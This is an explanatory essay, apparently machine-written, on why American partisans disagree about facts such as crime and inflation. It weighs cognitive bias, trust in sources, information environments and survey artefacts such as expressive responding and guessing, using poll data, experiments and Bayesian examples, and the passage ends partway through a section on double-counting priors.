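# Cognitive bias and its rivals as explanations of the "separate realities" of polarized societies

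## What has to be explained, and the explanations on offer

Factual polarization is disagreement between political camps about what is true, as opposed to what they want. People who say that the citizens of a democracy live in "separate realities" usually mean this. American opinion on crime is one of the best-documented cases. Every autumn the polling company Gallup asks Americans whether there is more crime in the country than a year ago, or less. In October 2024, 90% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said there was more, according to Gallup's *Smaller Majorities Say Crime In U.S. Is Serious, Increasing*. The 61-point gap was the widest since the series began in 1989.

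The official statistics do not support the 90%, though they are less consistent than many commentators suppose. The FBI's *“Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2024” Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) reports that violent crime fell by 4.5% that year and property crime by 8.1%, counting only crimes that police agencies recorded. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (2025) uses interviews with the public, so it also covers unreported crimes. It found that 1.45% of people suffered a violent crime, a share similar to that in 2023. Respondents in October 2024 could not have looked up the answer, because the latest federal statistics then covered 2023. For that year too, the FBI reported a decrease and the Bureau no change.

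Two years later, after Donald Trump had returned to the presidency in January 2025, the partisan gap had reversed. In Gallup's November 2026 poll, 35% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats said that crime had risen (reported in Asher (2026), *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*). Reported crime was by then falling faster than before. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) shows that violent crime fell 9.3% and property crime fell 12.4% in 2025, and that violent crime fell further in the first half of 2026.

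Most Americans think that Republican and Democratic voters disagree on basic facts as well as on plans and policies. *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts* (Shearer, 2025) reports that 80% said so in a Pew Research Center survey of 9,482 adults in March 2025. The share was similar among Democrats (83%) and Republicans (79%), and it was 81% in 2016, when Pew asked about Trump and Clinton supporters.

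Pew then asked the people who saw such disagreement about two possible reasons for it. In this group, 67% said a major reason was that partisans interpret the same information differently, 53% said a major reason was that they get different information, and 40% chose both. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg 2026), a work of economic theory, cites the 67% as the share of Americans who attribute the disagreement primarily to interpretation. But Pew did not ask anyone to rank the reasons, and only about 27% of the group called interpretation a major reason without saying the same of information. These are also lay opinions about other voters, so they are poor evidence of what causes the disagreement, though a fair guide to how the public sees it.

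### Facts, values, policies and dislike

The claim that crime rose last year is a factual belief, which evidence could show to be wrong. The view that safety matters more than privacy is a value, which no crime statistic could refute. The view that the city should hire more police is a policy preference, which normally rests on a value and some factual beliefs. Affective polarization, the dislike and distrust of the opposing camp, is a feeling about people. People can agree that crime fell but disagree about the police budget, or agree about the budget but detest each other's party.

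The four tend to occur together. *Understanding factual belief polarization* (Rekker and Harteveld, 2022) used the 2021 Dutch election study to examine beliefs about income inequality, immigration and climate change. On all three, political opponents saw the facts differently, and the differences were greatest among those who felt most hostile to the other side. They were also greater among the highly educated and the politically interested, which is hard to explain if the gap comes from ignorance. The correlation with hostility leaves open whether hostility widens the factual gap, the gap increases hostility, or something else causes both.

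Some disagreements that look factual are largely about interpretation. Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, argues in the *Persuasion* essay *Right and Left Are Seeing Two Different Worlds* that the deepest divisions are of this kind, as when people accept the same facts about a killing but disagree over whether it was an isolated tragedy or a symptom of something larger. This is called interpretive polarization.

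### Five features of the divide

A satisfactory explanation has to account for how large the gap in beliefs is, which side believes what, why unrelated beliefs cluster by party, why beliefs persist despite contrary evidence, and why these patterns vary between countries, periods and topics.

The size of the partisan gap matters because an explanation can overestimate it as well as underestimate it. In October 2024, the share of people who said crime was rising nationally was 61 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. For crime in their own area, the gap was 46 points (69% against 23%). A theory that partisans cannot perceive the same world would struggle to explain the 29% of Democrats who agreed with most Republicans about the nation, and would struggle more to explain why the national gap had shrunk to 10 points by 2026.

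An explanation also has to account for which side holds which belief. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants and found that liberals and conservatives alike rate identical information more favourably when it suits their own side. If both camps share this tendency, it cannot by itself explain why Republicans were more likely to think crime was rising in 2024 and Democrats in 2026. The party of the president explains this much better. The Marshall Project (2025), a news organisation that covers criminal justice, found in Gallup's data that Republicans were more likely to see rising crime under Obama and Biden than under Bush and Trump, and Democrats the reverse. By Asher's count, the president's party has been the more pessimistic one about crime in only 5 of the last 32 years surveyed.

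Beliefs cluster when a person's view on one question tends to predict their view on another that is logically unrelated. For example, an American's view on whether crime rose last year is a decent guide to their view on how fast the planet is warming. Danenberg calls the equivalent pattern in policy views issue alignment and distinguishes it from divergence, in which the camps move further apart on each issue. Both have grown among American politicians since the 1970s. Legislators' economic positions predicted their positions on affirmative action in the 1990s much better than they had predicted positions on civil rights in the 1960s. A flaw in reasoning that affected each belief separately could harden all of them without explaining why they cluster.

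People most often suspect irrationality when beliefs persist despite contrary evidence, but that persistence is easy to overstate. Many Republicans went on believing that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election after courts, officials and journalists had rejected the claim, and several attempts by researchers to correct the belief failed. But in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), researchers gave Republicans a much larger amount of accurate, balanced information, and their confidence in elections rose and stayed higher. On crime, Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025) reports that the share of Republicans who thought crime was increasing fell 36 points in one year. The faster fall in crime could justify part of that drop, but not the simultaneous rise among Democrats.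 So a theory has to explain beliefs that resist some evidence for years and then shift within months of an election.

Variation is the hardest thing to explain for any theory that rests on human nature, because human nature did not change much between 1990 and 2024. According to Gallup, supporters of the two parties saw the crime problem in much the same way under George H.W. Bush and Bill Clinton, and Asher notes that the large partisan gaps over the safety of particular cities were mostly absent 20 years ago. Countries differ as well. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* found that, as the pandemic went on, ideology and party came to predict Americans' misperceptions of the disease better than reasoning skill did. The same shift did not happen in Britain.

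### The explanations on offer

The theory of general bias traces the divide to a flaw in how people form beliefs of any kind. In motivated reasoning, as *Tea Party Health Narratives and Belief Polarization* describes it, people seek out information that suits them, find it more convincing, and argue against information that does not suit them. Some versions of the theory require no motive, only a trapped prior, which is a belief so strong that it biases how people perceive contrary evidence until that evidence no longer weakens the belief.

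Others point to source trust, meaning how accurate a person believes an outlet, expert or acquaintance to be. Almost nobody counts crimes personally, so people who trust different authorities will reach different conclusions even if they all reason equally well. Gallup suggests that low ratings of the FBI and the Justice Department, especially among Republicans, may have affected how people received the crime reports. In the COVID-19 research, trust in news media predicted Americans' misperceptions more consistently than party or ideology did.

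A third group of researchers explains the divide by the information environment, meaning the news, posts, conversations and experiences that reach a person. This includes elite cues, which are signals from party leaders about what their side believes. For example, the Council on Criminal Justice, a research organisation, notes that leading Republicans have described cities as plagued by runaway crime. Gallup thinks partisan differences over crime probably reflect party positioning and campaign strategy as much as differences in what the two groups experience.

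Values may also shape people's beliefs by influencing which facts they attend to and how they interpret them. Asher observes that one respondent may understand "crime" as car burglaries and another as murder. What a person most fears or condemns will influence which meaning they have in mind. On this account, the camps are partly answering different questions.

Part of the gap may also be a product of surveys. Respondents lose nothing by giving a partisan answer, so some may give one more partisan than their underlying perception, which is known as expressive responding. Williams holds that the gap shrinks substantially when researchers pay for accuracy, offer a "don't know" option and screen out inattentive respondents. However, Dolan (2025) reports a study by the political scientist Matthew Graham suggesting that the partisan gap in views of the economy after Trump's 2024 victory was largely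 sincere.

### Sufficient, necessary and amplifying causes

Few researchers deny that bias exists or that people watch different news. Researchers disagree about whether bias alone could produce the divide, which depends on what kind of cause it is. A sufficient cause produces the effect on its own. A necessary cause must be present for the effect to occur. An amplifier enlarges or prolongs an effect that something else has started, but produces little or nothing by itself.

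Suppose, hypothetically, that two camps with the same information end up with no gap between them, whether or not they are biased, while camps with different information end up 20 points apart if they reason without bias and 50 points apart if they reason with it. Bias is then neither sufficient nor necessary for a gap, yet removing it would shrink the 50-point gap by 30 points. Giving everyone the same information would close the gap entirely. One researcher could truthfully report that most of the gap depends on bias and another that all of it depends on information. The two shares add up to more than the whole because bias widens the gap that different information creates, so both shares include the same 30 points. Arguments over how much of a gap is due to bias often go wrong because of this overlap.

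To test whether one general bias is sufficient to explain the gap between the camps, one would hold their information, trust and values equal and see whether a gap still opens. To test whether the bias is necessary, one would remove it, in a model or an experiment, and see whether the gap survives. A defender of the general-bias theory can reply that chance differences in starting opinion are enough, because they will grow once people discount whatever contradicts them. That is a reasonable explanation of why the gap persists, and perhaps of its size. It is a weaker explanation of why opinions cluster, because chance differences on crime, climate and vaccines would not line up by party unless something coordinated them.

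The alternative explanations face the same test. If differences in information alone explained the divide, camps that knew the same things should agree. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* reports that the psychologists Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski compared the protection of political identity with differences in knowledge as causes of partisan belief, and concluded that knowing the facts is not the whole explanation.

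### Bayes' rule

To call a belief biased, one needs a standard for how far evidence ought to move it. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how probable the claim seemed to the person before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

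Suppose a woman doubts that crime fell in her city last year and puts the probability at 10%, or odds of 9 to 1 against. Her newspaper then reports a fall. She thinks the paper would print such a report 80% of the time if crime had fallen and 40% of the time if it had not, so the likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2. Her odds become 4.5 to 1 against, a probability of about 18%. She has updated her belief correctly, and she still thinks the claim is probably false.

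Her neighbour starts at 9 to 1 in favour and reads the same report with the same confidence in the paper. His odds rise to 18 to 1, or from 90% to about 95%. Both have doubled their odds in favour, which is parallel updating, but they remain 77 points apart. Lasting disagreement after shared evidence therefore does not prove bias. The disagreement should fade, though, if evidence keeps coming. After four independent reports of the same strength, she would be at 64% and he at 99%. Classic results in probability theory generalise this convergence. Because careful reasoners ought to converge, as Danenberg recounts, many theorists have added biases to their models to produce polarization.

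The rival explanations affect different parts of the formula. People who have seen different information have different priors. Distrust changes the likelihood ratio. If the woman believed that the paper printed reassuring stories whatever happened, the ratio would be 1 and she would stay at 9 to 1 against. If she believed that it did so mostly when things were getting worse, the ratio would fall below 1, and the report would push her further from her neighbour. This would be belief polarization, in which two people move apart after seeing the same evidence, even though she had applied the formula correctly. A biased reader also ends up with too low a ratio, but because the report is unwelcome. Values do not appear in the formula, although they can influence which claims a person bothers to check.

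Motivated reasoning and Bayesian updating from different priors are hard to tell apart when an observer sees only people's answers. Danish voters in one experiment were about 31 percentage points more likely to believe a factual claim about immigration when it supported their political leanings, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. Either process would produce that result. *Believing and sharing misinformation, fact-checks, and accurate information on social media* raises the same ambiguity about beliefs during the pandemic. To separate the two, researchers have to measure what people believed beforehand, give them evidence of known strength, and see how far their beliefs move.

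## How far apart partisans' factual beliefs are: evidence from surveys

Political scientists have spent two decades trying to measure how much of the factual gap in surveys comes from expressive responding.

In 2026 Matthew Graham of Temple University pooled the raw data from 44 American studies in 25 articles and preprints, about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people, and analysed all of it in the same way. Most of the studies compared people who answered factual questions in the ordinary way with people who had a reason or an opportunity to answer more sincerely, such as money for correct answers.

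Graham coded every answer from 0, the most Democratic option, to 1, the most Republican. When people answered in the ordinary way, the average Republican and the average Democrat differed by about 19% of the scale. Among people with a reason to be sincere, the gap was about 14%, roughly a quarter smaller. On a question with two possible answers, a 19% gap means that, for example, 60% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats chose the more Republican answer. On a five-point scale, it is less than the distance between neighbouring points.

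Exaggeration could account for more than a quarter of the gap, because some of the treatments were weak. The researchers also chose questions on which they already suspected partisan bias, so the gap on a typical factual question is probably below 19%. But some gaps are much wider than the average. If a quarter of the 61-point gap that Gallup found on crime in October 2024 came from expressive responding, about 46 points would remain.

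### The correlation between the camps

Graham also compared the two parties' average answers across 242 questions. Their correlation was 0.81 when people answered in the ordinary way and 0.86 when they had a reason to be sincere. The Democratic averages therefore account statistically for about two-thirds of the variation in the Republican averages across questions in the first case, and about three-quarters in the second. When Democrats leaned towards the Republican-friendly answer to a question, Republicans usually leaned further towards it, as one would expect if both camps were responding to many of the same facts.

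The high correlation between Democrats' and Republicans' answers is difficult to reconcile with literally separate realities. If people took their factual beliefs only from their party, one camp's answers would be a poor guide to the other's. But the correlation can be high even when there is a consistent gap between the camps. For example, if 10%, 30%, 60% and 80% of Democrats accept four claims, and 25%, 50%, 70% and 95% of Republicans do, the correlation is 0.99, although Republicans are 15 points more likely on average to accept a claim. The correlation is also between party averages, so it is weak evidence about the most committed members of either party. Together, the 14–19% gap and the correlation suggest a moderate difference on top of a large amount of agreement.

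### Misreporting and biased inference

Expressive responding has at least two possible causes. Suppose a pollster asks a Democrat, while Trump is president, whether prices are rising faster than a year ago. Her own grocery bill has barely changed. She may believe that inflation is steady but say it is rising to show her disapproval of Trump. Researchers call this deliberate misreporting, or cheerleading. Or she may have no figure in mind, start from the thought that Trump is handling the economy badly, and conclude that prices must be rising faster before she has thought about her groceries. Researchers call this congenial inference. In this case she answers sincerely, but her answer is still a poor summary of what she knows.

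Whether a respondent misreports her belief or makes a biased inference, the survey exaggerates how far partisanship has distorted her perceptions. A respondent who misreports still has an accurate belief and might use it when she votes, but one who makes a biased inference may well make the same inference in the voting booth.

Researchers have developed several ways of detecting exaggeration, but few can separate the two causes. The table gives the average effects Graham calculated, in percentage points of the response scale.

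| Technique | What the researchers do | Effect on the partisan gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for accuracy | Pay for correct answers | About 6 points smaller, or a third | People may look up the answer or guess what the researchers believe |
| Request or pledge | Ask people to be honest or accurate | About 2 points smaller | A weak treatment |
| Unasked question | Let people express the opinion they most want to express | About 2 points smaller, but inconsistent | May change how people understand the original question |
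| List experiment | Ask only how many statements on a list a person accepts | None detected | Probably removes only the pressure of being observed |
| Implausible answer | Offer an answer that almost nobody could believe | Strong evidence, few studies | Suits very few topics |
| Check against records | Compare answers with official data | Strong evidence, one study | People may misremember |

Payment is the most common technique and appears to have the largest effect, but it could work by discouraging lies or by making people think harder. Larger payments have not clearly worked better than small ones. Payment did better than a simple request for honesty or accuracy in only one of three experiments that compared them. Some researchers pay for predictions so that people cannot look up the answers. In an experiment by the political scientists Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar, people could choose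 which information to consult before they answered. Payment did not change what they chose, which suggests that it discouraged misreporting more than it changed how people reasoned.

The best evidence of deliberate misreporting comes from a study of inauguration crowds. After Trump claimed that his 2017 crowd was larger than Barack Obama's in 2009, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people a picture of each and asked which contained more people. Obama's crowd was obviously larger, but about 15% of Republicans chose the picture of Trump's, compared with 4% of Democrats. Poor eyesight or ignorance cannot easily explain that difference. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* describes a later study with the same design, in which strong Republicans were more likely to choose the wrong picture than people who only leaned Republican. People who chose it were also more likely to endorse the claim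 that Obama is the Antichrist, so expressive responding may be most common with the most outlandish claims.

These results show that some partisans knowingly give false answers, but also that about 85% of Republicans gave the right answer when it was obvious and embarrassing to their side. The method works only if the researcher can assume that nobody actually believes the false answer, which is rarely the case for claims about crime, vaccines or the economy.

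Voting records provide a similar check. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, researchers asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted and compared the answers with official records. A sizeable share of the Republicans who usually voted by post claimed they usually voted in person.

Survey respondents may sometimes answer a different question from the one they were asked. A diner who had excellent service and terrible food may rate the service as terrible if nobody asks about the food. In the same way, Democrats and Republicans often classify opinions they agree with as facts, and they do so less if they can first say whether they agree. Graham found consistent evidence for this kind of substitution in only one of the five articles that tested for it.

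If either account of expressive responding were complete, strong partisans should exaggerate more than weak ones, and educated people, who know which answer favours which party, should exaggerate more than others. Graham found neither pattern. The treatments reduced the partisan gap by 17% among people who leaned towards a party, 27% among weak partisans and 21% among strong partisans. He concludes that misreporting sometimes happens but that researchers do not yet understand most of the reduction their treatments produce.

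Exaggeration also varies by subject. The evidence for it is strongest on the economy, guns, immigration, minor news stories and the president's popularity, and weakest on COVID-19. The evidence is also weak for the consequential false belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (Graham and Yair, 2022) tested that belief with requests for honest answers, a list experiment, chances to express related feelings, and bets on predictions that followed from the claim. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it, though only about half were confident.

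### Guessing

Polls may also exaggerate the gap between partisans' beliefs by making people guess. Many people have never thought about a factual question until a pollster asks it, and if the poll offers no "don't know" option, they have to guess. Partisans tend to guess in their party's favour.

In *A Measurement Gap*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) tested how much question design affects the measured gap between partisans, using nine questions on topics such as Obama's birthplace, voter fraud and global warming. They randomly assigned 1,253 people to different versions of the questions. One version imitated common polling practice, with no "don't know" option and phrases such as "some people believe" before a false claim. In that version, people were 35 percentage points more likely to choose the correct answer when it suited their party than when it did not. When the researchers offered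 "don't know", discouraged guessing and removed the extra wording, the gap fell to about 22 points. When they counted only answers that people gave with complete confidence, it fell to about 10.

Small changes in a question's wording also affect the partisan gap. In a 2012 poll, researchers asked whether unemployment had risen since the 2010 elections, reminding some people that Republicans had regained control of Congress and others that Democrats had kept the Senate. The reminder about Democrats widened the gap by about 16 points. If people had been reporting a figure they remembered, the reminder would have made no difference.

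The participants in the main experiment were online workers, who may not be typical voters. The measure also counts only confident knowledge of the truth, so it would miss a difference in how many people are confidently wrong. Still, the results suggest that part of the gap in ordinary polls comes from partisan guesses by people who know very little about the question. On this evidence, partisans hold fewer opposing convictions, and know less, than polls imply.

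Because Gallup's crime question offers a choice between "more" and "less," it is easy to answer with a guess. Some people who answered it in 2024 may have had no firm belief, which would help explain how the gap could shrink so quickly afterwards.

### Inflation before and after the 2024 election

The economy is especially useful for studying partisan gaps in factual beliefs, because partisans' views of it change when the presidency changes hands and official statistics later show who was right. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) surveyed about 1,000 Americans in September 2024, under Joe Biden, and about 1,000 in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump's inauguration. About half of the second group had also taken the first survey. Everyone predicted inflation over the following year. Some people received a flat fee, while others could earn up to $10, paid a year later,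 depending on how close their prediction came to the official figure.

| Expected inflation (%) | Democrats, flat fee | Republicans, flat fee | Democrats, paid for accuracy | Republicans, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, mean | 2.1 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| September 2024, median | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| March 2025, mean | 14.9 | −1.6 | 6.3 | −0.6 |
| March 2025, median | 5.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

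Without payment for accuracy, Democrats' average inflation forecast rose from about 2% to about 15% after their party lost the presidency, while Republicans' fell from about 7% to below zero. Rholes and Wabitsch measured the gap between the parties as the average number of percentage points by which one party's forecasts would have to change for the two sets to match. Payment reduced this gap by 75% in September 2024, from 8.6 points to 2.2, and by 66% in March 2025, from 18.2 points to 6.1. They conclude that about 70% of the partisan disagreement in ordinary surveys of inflation expectations is cheap talk, meaning answers that people give because nothing depends on them.

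The gap between medians shrank less. In March 2025 the median Democrat on a flat fee expected 5% inflation and the median Republican 1.8%, a gap of 3.2 points. Paying for accuracy reduced it to 2 points, or by a little over a third. Much of the 66% reduction therefore came from a minority who gave extreme forecasts because they had no reason to be careful, rather than to cheer for their party. Independents, who have no party to cheer for, also gave lower forecasts when paid for accuracy in September 2024, averaging 3.4% instead of 8.4%. People paid for accuracy were also less likely to give a round number, which suggests that they were taking more trouble.

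Carelessness cannot be the whole explanation, though. The task was identical in both surveys, but payment changed Republicans' answers much more than Democrats' in September 2024, and Democrats' much more than Republicans' in March 2025. Partisan feeling seems to influence which way people exaggerate and how far, even if they are not deliberately lying.

Rholes and Wabitsch also showed every participant the Federal Reserve's own inflation forecast and asked them to predict again. Among participants paid a flat fee, Republicans gave the forecast slightly less weight than Democrats did. Among those paid for accuracy, that difference disappeared on average, but supporters of the president's party gave the forecast more weight than supporters of the other party did, mostly among people who were not optimistic about the economy.

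Graham reached a different conclusion about the economy in 2025. As Dolan reports, he asked more than 2,800 adults that April and May to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation, and offered some of them $2 for a correct answer. People offered the bonus spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, but Republicans were still 0.38 standard deviations more positive than Democrats, compared with 0.44 without the bonus, a change small enough to be chance. A gap of 0.44 means the average Republican was more positive than about two-thirds of Democrats. When Graham asked people to write down their thoughts before answering, those offered the bonus reasoned in much the same way as the others.

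The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Both used the same online platform in the spring of 2025, and both asked for forecasts that nobody could look up. Rholes and Wabitsch measured the distance between whole sets of open-ended inflation forecasts, a distance that a few extreme answers can greatly increase, and they paid participants more for greater accuracy. Graham combined three statistics and found that people's inflation forecasts were less stable than their growth forecasts and less indicative of their general view of the economy. Payment most likely removes many extreme forecasts but leaves a real, moderate difference in how partisans see the economy.

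Binder, Couture and Smit found that Republicans expected much lower inflation than Democrats after Trump took office. This difference may rest on reasons. When asked to explain in their own words, people most often mentioned tariffs and Trump himself. Someone who thinks tariffs raise prices, and who hears a president promise tariffs, has a reason other than partisan cheerleading to expect more inflation.

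*Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding*, which used Gallup's daily surveys, found that partisanship affected people's answers about the national economy more than their answers about their own finances. The partisan gap is also wider on crime in the nation than on crime in people's own area. People know a good deal about their own lives, but for the country they depend on news, inference and their opinion of whoever is in charge.

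### Do people act on these beliefs?

People who act on a belief, especially when they give something up to do so, probably hold it. Rholes and Wabitsch cite several studies in which partisan optimism or pessimism about the economy affected how much people spent. They also cite Carola Binder and colleagues, who found that Republicans' inflation expectations became less stable and that this led to differences in actual inflation between regions. Economists have also linked partisan differences in belief to differences in stock investments.

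Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, describe a study in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked Americans in April 2020 to predict the number of COVID-19 cases. Democrats predicted more cases than Republicans did, and paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the gap. Location data from millions of mobile phones also showed that people in Republican-voting counties kept their distance from others less than people in Democratic-voting counties did, even after the researchers controlled for other likely differences between the counties.

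This evidence makes it unlikely that the gap exists only in what people say in surveys, but it does not prove that the factual beliefs caused the behaviour. People might have stayed at home, or gone out, because of what it signalled to their neighbours. Similarly, people's general mood about the country could influence both what they tell pollsters and what they buy.

### Does payment reveal what people believe?

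Malka and Adelman doubt that paying survey respondents reveals truer beliefs than the partisan ones they otherwise report. They note that the early experiments mostly used questions on which the parties barely disagreed, such as the cost of servicing the national debt, and the gaps were only 9 to 15 points without payment. On more contested matters, such as the scientific consensus on global warming or illegal votes in 2016, Peterson and Iyengar found gaps that were mostly between 30 and 50 points, and payment reduced them by only about a third. In a separate study of COVID-19 beliefs, payment did not reduce the gaps at all.

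They also argue that researchers have sometimes misread the effect of paying respondents. A Republican who expects the researcher to believe the official figure can earn the bonus by giving it, whatever he thinks. In one well-known experiment, John Bullock and colleagues paid people for answering "don't know" as well as for correct answers, then counted "don't know" as neutral. This could have removed sincere guesses along with insincere claims. The payments did not make people's answers more accurate.

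Malka and Adelman's more fundamental objection is that everyday life rewards loyalty. A partisan who admits an inconvenient fact may annoy friends and relatives, and gets no bonus for it. They suggest that the unusual answer may be the disloyal one that people give for a few dollars in private, where it has little social consequence. They cite an experiment in which Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews paid people for correct answers to political questions. The partisan gap was about 5 points when each person's own answer decided whether they earned the money. It was about 13 points when a majority vote decided, so that no individual's choice mattered much. Voters in a national election are much more like the people in the majority vote.

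If they are right, unpaid answers may be the better guide to how people will vote. In Bullock's data, unpaid factual beliefs did predict vote choice more strongly than paid ones. Graham draws a different conclusion. He argues that behaving as if an election was stolen does not make someone a believer, and that a measure of belief should be accurate whether or not it predicts behaviour. Both points can be true. Paid answers are probably closer to what people would say if they were trying to be right, and unpaid answers may be closer to what they say and do as partisans. But neither kind of answer supports the idea that most of the gap is pretence.

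People may also accept an unwelcome fact without changing their politics. The political scientist Martin Bisgaard found that partisans who accepted bad economic news under a president of their own party tended to hold the president less responsible for the economy. Partisans then agree on the facts but remain polarized in how they interpret them.

Paying for correct answers might also fail when nobody knows the answer. A partisan who has read the official unemployment rate can give it when paid, but can judge an unfamiliar claim only by a general picture of the world. For *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) took 20 little-known findings from academic journals, each of which suited either liberals or conservatives, and reversed half of them to make them false. Liberals and conservatives then judged which were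 true. In the first experiment, people who could gain or lose 10 cents on each answer still accepted 66% of the true claims that suited their side, against 47% of those that did not. Payment reduced the overall bias by about a third.

The researchers then raised the payment to $1.50 per answer, and the bias fell by only 22%. In a third experiment, they penalized people for wrongly accepting a claim but not for rejecting one, so anyone in doubt could safely reject it. Substantial bias remained, which suggests that many people were confident in their mistakes. Across the first two experiments, 66% to 78% of the partisan difference remained when people were paid.

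Stein and colleagues present this as a contrast with earlier research on familiar claims, but the difference is modest. Payment removed about a third of the gap in the average study that Graham reanalysed, and between a fifth and a third of it in their study. Both results suggest that the gap is largely sincere. They do not show that bias in how people weigh evidence causes the gap, because different prior beliefs could also produce it.

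### Knowledge gaps by party and by social group

Factors other than party also divide people over facts. In *Is Journalistic Truth Dead*, Angelucci and Prat (2024) tested knowledge of major political news in 11 monthly surveys with 15,000 Americans and found that ignorance was far more common than confident belief in a falsehood. When offered a true story and a fake one, 47% of people confidently chose the true story, 3% confidently chose the fake one, and the other half were unsure.

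Angelucci and Prat found that people were more likely to recognise a true story if it suited their party, but this effect was up to ten times smaller than the differences between socioeconomic groups. In an opinion article in The Hill, researchers who had measured voters' awareness of news stories reported that voters were 10% to 30% less likely to know about stories unfavourable to their own party. Age mattered most, and the best-informed people were mostly between 50 and 70. Wealthy, educated white men over 47 knew the most, while young, low-income minority women with little education knew the least.

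This comparison puts the partisan gap in proportion, but only for one kind of fact. The American Economic Association's *Information inequality* (2024) tested whether voters could tell true news stories from false ones, as assessed by mainstream journalists. People may recognise the same stories and still disagree about whether crime is rising or what causes inflation, because those beliefs draw on much more than one month's headlines. Large differences by age or education also do not by themselves create hostile camps, since both parties have supporters of all ages and education levels. Differences by party matter more for polarization than their size suggests, because the two sides are competing for power.

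### How far apart people think they are

Most Americans told Pew that the two parties' voters cannot agree on basic facts, but the measured gap is moderate. People seem to overestimate how far apart the two sides' beliefs are, at least on the subjects researchers have tested.

When economists asked consumers to estimate the average Democrat's and the average Republican's inflation forecast, people correctly identified which party expected higher inflation but consistently exaggerated the difference. They also tended to see themselves as more moderate than other supporters of their own party. Democrats and Republicans gave similar estimates of the gap, except in the week before the 2024 election.

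Partisans also misjudge each other's attitudes. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), researchers asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans for their attitudes to environmentally friendly products, then asked them to guess how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by about 1.5 standard deviations. They thought the average Republican opposed these products, when the average Republican moderately favoured them. Republicans' estimates of Democrats were off by only about 0.24 standard deviations. The study measured values more than facts and covered a single subject, so it is not evidence that Democrats misjudge their opponents more in general.

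Reports of survey results may encourage such mistakes. Graham told Dolan that people often make sweeping statements about what Democrats and Republicans think based on differences of 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. When the difference is that size, many Democrats hold views more typical of Republicans than the average Republican does, and the reverse is equally common.

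## Theories that trace the divide to one general bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that support what one already believes. Psychologists have found it in doctors and scientists as well as voters. If the bias is strong enough, it might by itself explain why Democrats and Republicans disagree about crime or the climate, because evidence would fail to bring together people who start with different opinions. Theorists disagree about how the bias works, especially whether it requires a motive.

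### Trapped priors

The theory of trapped priors starts from perception. The brain combines raw signals from the senses with context, largely expectations formed by earlier experience, and a person is aware only of the result. If someone dyes a white wine red, many drinkers will say it tastes like red wine. Their taste buds send the same signals, but the colour has changed what they expect, and they cannot separate the signals from the expectation.

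People treat testimony in a similar way. A Californian will believe a friend who mentions seeing a coyote on the way to work, but will doubt the same friend about a polar bear. Neither reaction is irrational. A loyal Democrat who hears two equally plausible arguments, one for each party, and accepts only the Democratic one may be reasoning in much the same way. But a long run of good arguments for the other side should eventually change her mind, and some partisans never seem to change theirs.

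The theory compares such people to patients with phobias. Most children frightened by a dog later meet many harmless dogs and their fear fades, but in a phobia the fear persists. Therapists used to shut patients in a room with the thing they feared. On this account, a patient could spend an afternoon with a sleeping Rottweiler and come out more afraid. The dog's calm behaviour is mildly reassuring, but the patient expects danger so strongly that the experience as a whole is still terrifying, and his memory of it becomes another reason to fear dogs. Therapists now tend to begin with pictures of dogs, which frighten the patient much less, so he can notice that nothing bad has happened.

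Partisans may fall into the same trap with their opponents. When a Republican politician calls for law and order, a hostile listener may hear a wish to lock up Black people, and when a Democrat speaks of gay rights, a hostile listener may hear a plan to destroy the family. The listener then remembers the sinister meaning as something the politician revealed, and expects worse next time. Proponents of the theory also point out that people who know more science tend to be more partisan about scientific controversies. If these people had only started with a mistaken belief, each new fact should have brought them closer to the truth.

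Even a computer program with no feelings could have a trapped prior if it combined old beliefs with new evidence in a slightly wrong way. Emotion makes the trap more likely, though. The psychologist Omer Van den Bergh and colleagues, whose research inspired the theory, argue that when an experience is too distressing, the brain reduces the raw signal, so expectation determines more of what the person perceives.

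The theory's proponents do not think it explains self-serving beliefs, such as the tendency of rich people to think that low taxes on the rich help the economy, or of minimum-wage workers to think that raising the minimum wage would benefit everyone. They also doubt that any prior is immune to all evidence, and suggest that a prior may be trapped only relative to the amount of evidence a person is likely to meet. Nobody has a reliable test of how strong a person's priors are, so it is unclear how many partisans have trapped priors.

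### Counting the prior twice

Bayes' rule cannot trap people in a belief unless they are absolutely certain of it. The woman who doubted that crime had fallen in her city put the odds at 9 to 1 against, and a newspaper report with a likelihood ratio of 2 cut them to 4.5 to 1. Stronger evidence would have moved her further, and under the rule evidence for a claim can never make anyone doubt it more. Even someone who started at a million to one against would need only 20 such reports to think the claim probable.

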